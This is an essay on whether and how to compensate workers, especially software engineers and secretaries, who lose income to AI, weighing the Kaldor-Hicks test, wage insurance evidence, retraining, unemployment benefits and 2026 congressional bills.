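Freelancers who write software for foreign clients have no employer to pay severance, and layoff counts don't include them when a client stops ordering work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites platform data showing that job posts for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell by 21 percent, relative to posts for more manual work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

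Hasan also interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh in mid-2025, nine of them in software development. Five of the nine said AI was replacing freelance work. One web developer said clients now often build 60 to 70 percent of a project with AI tools, get stuck, and need a fairly senior developer for the rest. That leaves less paid work overall and almost none for beginners.

AI can also lower prices when clients don't use it for the work. A freelancer in search marketing told Hasan that clients justified low offers by saying they could do the job with AI. None of the nine developers described this pressure, so the evidence on prices comes from design and marketing. Most of the 30 participants were students whom Hasan found through personal contacts and Facebook groups, so their accounts show how prices can fall but not how often they do. Eighteen of the 30 supported their families fully or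 in part.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

The Pareto rule, named after Vilfredo Pareto, counts a change as an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Hardly any new technology meets it. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, now standard in economics, under which a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off.

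Suppose cheaper software is worth $30 billion a year to its customers, while 500,000 engineers each lose $40,000 a year, or $20 billion in total. The customers could fully compensate the engineers and still be $10 billion a year ahead. The change therefore passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if the customers pay the engineers nothing, because the test requires only that compensation be possible.

The usual objection to Kaldor's test is that the winners only have to be able to compensate the losers, and in practice they pay nothing. Amartya Sen argued that the test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, since then nobody has lost, and unconvincing if they don't. The test also values a dollar equally whoever gets it, so a bank's saving can cancel out a family's lost income. Kaldor knew that his test did not settle who should pay. Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, his example, made bread cheaper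 and landlords poorer, and he thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

Hicks had a better defence, that people who lose from one change gain from many others. An engineer who loses her job to AI has spent her life buying clothes, food and flights made cheaper by changes that put other people out of work. This argument is reasonable when losses are small and spread over a lifetime, but much less persuasive for someone who loses a third of his pay at 55, because he has little time left for later changes to make up the loss.

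From 1962 to 2022, the United States' Trade Adjustment Assistance programme gave money and training to people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that the programme spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each. The spending per person was substantial, but few people received help. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Equitable Growth, 2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help.

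### How strong is an engineer's claim?

One argument against special help for engineers is that they are well paid. The median developer earns about $85,000 a year more than the median American worker, or $850,000 over ten years before tax, enough to build savings that most workers never could. Engineers also have better prospects after a layoff. On Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity index, web developers score 97 out of 100, while the 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, who are about as exposed to AI, score 14.

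Engineers made a good living from software that replaced typists, travel agents and bank clerks, and nobody asked them to compensate those workers. If it was fair for them to bear their own losses, engineers have little reason to complain about bearing theirs.

The first reason to think displaced engineers are owed something is that they chose their field on the best information available. In 2024, government statisticians were still projecting that developer jobs would grow 17 percent over a decade, and it was reasonable for students to rely on that.

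The losses are also far more concentrated than the gains. In the example above, the $30 billion gain comes to about $90 a year for each person in the United States, while each displaced engineer loses $40,000. Most people would barely notice giving up part of their $90.

The strongest argument for helping displaced engineers is that they couldn't have bought protection, because there is no meaningful private market for insurance against falling wages. Hyman and colleagues suggest that this is because workers can't pledge their future earnings as collateral, and because those who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy a policy, which pushes up its price until people with safer jobs drop out. Savings are a poor substitute for insurance, which would spread the cost over everyone at risk. To cover a loss of $41,000 a year for ten years, an engineer would have to save $410,000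 against something that might never happen.

The failure to compensate typists is regrettable, and it doesn't justify treating engineers the same way. Most engineers also had no say in which jobs their employers automated.

### A laid-off engineer and a displaced secretary

Suppose a bank lays off an engineer and a secretary, both aged 55. He earned $136,000 and finds a job managing projects for $95,000. She earned $48,000 and finds one as a receptionist for $36,000. If they work until 65 and their pay stays at those levels, he loses $410,000 and she loses $120,000.

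He is owed more than three times as much as she is if the aim is to compensate people for their losses. But he still earns about twice what she did before the layoff, so she comes first if the aim is to help those most in need.

The arguments for his claim support hers just as well. She also chose her occupation in good faith, lost her pay so that others could have cheaper services, and had no way to insure against the loss. The arguments against his claim, his high past pay and good prospects, don't apply to her. If there is only enough money for one of them, she should get it.

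More than a quarter of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 had left the labour force when the government surveyed them in 2024, some of them unwillingly. An engineer who loses his job at 55 and never works again would have no wages and would wait ten years for Medicare, the public health insurance that starts at 65. Edwards (2026), an economist, calls health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term support for unemployed Americans. People who keep their employer's plan after a layoff have to pay the employer's share as well as their own.

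A job title is a poor guide to who needs help. It makes more sense to base payments on what happens to people after the layoff, and to cap the payments so that most of the money doesn't go to those who earned the most.

### Paying people who take a worse-paid job

Wage insurance generally pays people who take a worse-paid job part of the difference for a limited time. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, displaced workers normally had to train to keep extended unemployment benefits. From 2009, those aged 50 or over could instead take a new job and collect up to half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 could receive $5,000 a year.

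Hyman and colleagues used the age limit as a natural experiment. People who lose their jobs just after turning 50 are otherwise much like those who lose them just before, so any jump in later employment at 50 probably comes from the insurance. Disability benefits become easier to get at about that age, which could draw people out of work. To remove that effect, they made the same comparison among workers whose applications the Labor Department had rejected, and subtracted the result. They had earnings records for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

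Eligibility for wage insurance raised workers' chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but this effect faded to zero after four. Eligibility also raised their earnings over those four years by more than $18,000, not counting the insurance payments. This was about 26 percent more than the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify.

Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Eligible workers spent about 16 fewer weeks out of work over the four years. The insurance makes low offers more acceptable and gives people more reason to search harder. The economists found no sign that people settled for worse jobs, as measured by pay, pay growth and time in the new job. The government's savings on unemployment benefits and its extra tax revenue together exceeded the cost of the payments.

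These results are unusually good for a programme of this kind, but trials in Canada and Germany found small or unclear effects, partly because few people took part. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same economists, warns that employers might cut their wage offers if they knew many applicants had a subsidy. The sample was also older and less educated than displaced workers in general, although within it the effect did not differ by education.

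Few engineers would have qualified. The programme covered only job losses due to trade, which could include software work that a company moved abroad but not work that it gave to an AI system. It also excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 and capped total payments at $10,000. The 55-year-old project manager would get nothing. If he took a job at $49,000, he would reach the $10,000 limit in under three months and end the year better off than if he had taken one at $51,000. Those limits make sense for factory workers, but for engineers they would reward the kind of downward move that tends to cause lasting losses.

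Raising the limits would make the programme harder to pay for. If insurance got an engineer into a $95,000 job 16 weeks sooner, she would earn about $30,000 more. If taxes took a third of that, the government would collect about $10,000, but without a ceiling the insurance would pay her $41,000 over two years. Savings on unemployment benefits would close some of the gap, but probably not most of it. A ceiling of $10,000 or $15,000 with no income limit would come closer to paying for itself.

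### Retraining

Benjamin Hyman studied the training side of the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Workers could get help only if a government investigator decided that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and some investigators approved many more applications than others. The Department of Labor assigned cases more or less at random, so Hyman could compare workers who got a lenient investigator with similar workers who got a strict one. Ten years later, those whose applications succeeded had earned about $50,000 more in total. The yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the end of the decade.

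That is a good return, but the programme seems to help people reach their next job more than it solves their problem permanently. The effect of the training is also hard to separate from that of the long unemployment benefits that came with it. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found in Virginia's records that wage insurance and the programme's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance is the better choice for most 55-year-olds, since they can start earning straight away.

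The most impressive results for training come from programmes that prepare people for jobs in one industry, often with employers' advice on what to teach. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviews randomised trials of four such programmes. The programmes raised participants' earnings by at least 12 percent, and by a third or more in the best case, mainly by getting people into better-paid occupations. But they chose low-wage workers, and several trained people for jobs in information technology, the industry that displaced engineers are leaving.

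No comparable trial seems to have tested retraining for graduates who used to earn six figures, and there are reasons to expect it to help them less. A course can easily move someone from a $25,000 job to a $32,000 one, but few courses lead back to $136,000. Hyman and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 studies, which found that training and similar programmes do less for older workers. Goldman's results for retraining were more hopeful, but engineers have no obvious next step up.

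### Unemployment benefits

Unemployment insurance is the only one of these programmes that a laid-off engineer can count on today. In most states it lasts up to 26 weeks, and each state sets a maximum weekly payment. It helps people pay the rent while they look for work, but does little to raise their pay in the next job. Manning and Aguirre report that nine extra weeks of benefits in Austria raised later pay by 0.5 percent, while a study in Germany found that longer benefits lowered later pay.

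Unemployment insurance misses many of the people most at risk from AI, labour experts told Casselman (2026) for *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*. Graduates who have not found a job usually have too little work history to qualify, and freelancers generally have no employer paying into the system. Some people who qualify never apply because the rules confuse them or the forms are too complicated, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

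The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October, would make benefits more generous. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly payment would be 75 percent of the worker's weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, or the state's maximum if that is lower. That maximum would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

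The table applies these rules to the engineer and the secretary in a state where the average weekly wage is $1,500 and the maximum is as low as the bill allows. It also shows what each would get from wage insurance on the old programme's terms, if those terms covered workers displaced by AI.

| | Engineer ($136,000, then $95,000) | Secretary ($48,000, then $36,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay before the layoff | $2,615 | $923 |
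| Weekly benefit under Wyden's bill | $1,000 (38% of old pay) | $692 (75%) |
| Wage insurance on the old terms | Nothing | $10,000 |

The engineer gets more money each week, but it replaces a much smaller share of his pay. This arrangement seems about right if the purpose is to keep people out of hardship. The money would not protect an engineer with a large mortgage and little savings for long.

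### Proposals in Congress

Wyden's bill is one of several that members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced in 2026. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would also provide "transition wages" for people who retrain after technology displaces them, and a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the normal unemployment system, such as gig workers. The allowance could help graduates too, if the final rules admitted people without a work history. Wyden has proposed paying for aid to workers with a separate tax on data centres.

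Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, would make the companies that gain most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). This would add an actual payment to the compensation test. In Kelly's collection of endorsements, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics says the bill would help early- and mid-career workers. Senator Mark Warner's bill would fund retraining and training accounts that workers could take from job to job (HRCI, *AI Workforce Legislation Introduced*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announces a House bill against mass unemployment caused by AI.

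Many of the bills centre on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Training is the kind of help with the least evidence behind it for engineers. Wage insurance has better evidence but gets less attention in Congress, although think tanks have taken it up. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a federal version, using the example of a 56-year-old whom automation pushes into a lower-paid job. Litan, who first proposed insuring workers' earnings in the 1980s, sets out a costed plan for a related kind of insurance in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026).

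Under Wyden's bill, benefits could last 52 weeks, but only once national unemployment reached 8.5 percent. If 30 percent of software engineers lost their jobs and about 135,000 of them were unemployed at the next count, the national rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The developer unemployment rate could therefore pass 10 percent without any engineer getting an extra week of benefits.

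Any programme for people displaced by AI also has to decide whose job loss AI caused. Investigators for Trade Adjustment Assistance often had to guess whether imports or new machines had caused a layoff, and they approved about 61 percent of applications. Identifying AI as the cause would be even harder, because the reasons companies give for layoffs are so unreliable. An engineer could lose support because her employer gave "restructuring" as the reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for helping people who lose a job for any reason. This would cost more, but it would be simpler and fairer, and it would treat engineers and secretaries alike.

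Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, oppose this kind of expansion, arguing that earlier aid did little for workers, raised costs for everyone else and could leave millions of people idle. They have a point about programmes that pay people only while they are out of work. Their case against wage insurance is weaker, since it pays people only once they have a job, and the American version got them back to work faster and saved the government money.

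For now, Congress has made the system smaller. The Labor Department used to certify more than 100,000 workers a year for Trade Adjustment Assistance, but the programme had only 6,886 participants in the 2023 financial year, according to the department's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). The *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a House bill from March, would revive the programme and, according to Congress.wiki's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, extend it to teleworkers and people who work through staffing agencies. That would cover more software workers, but still only those who lost their jobs to trade.

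Blake thinks Wyden's bill is unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
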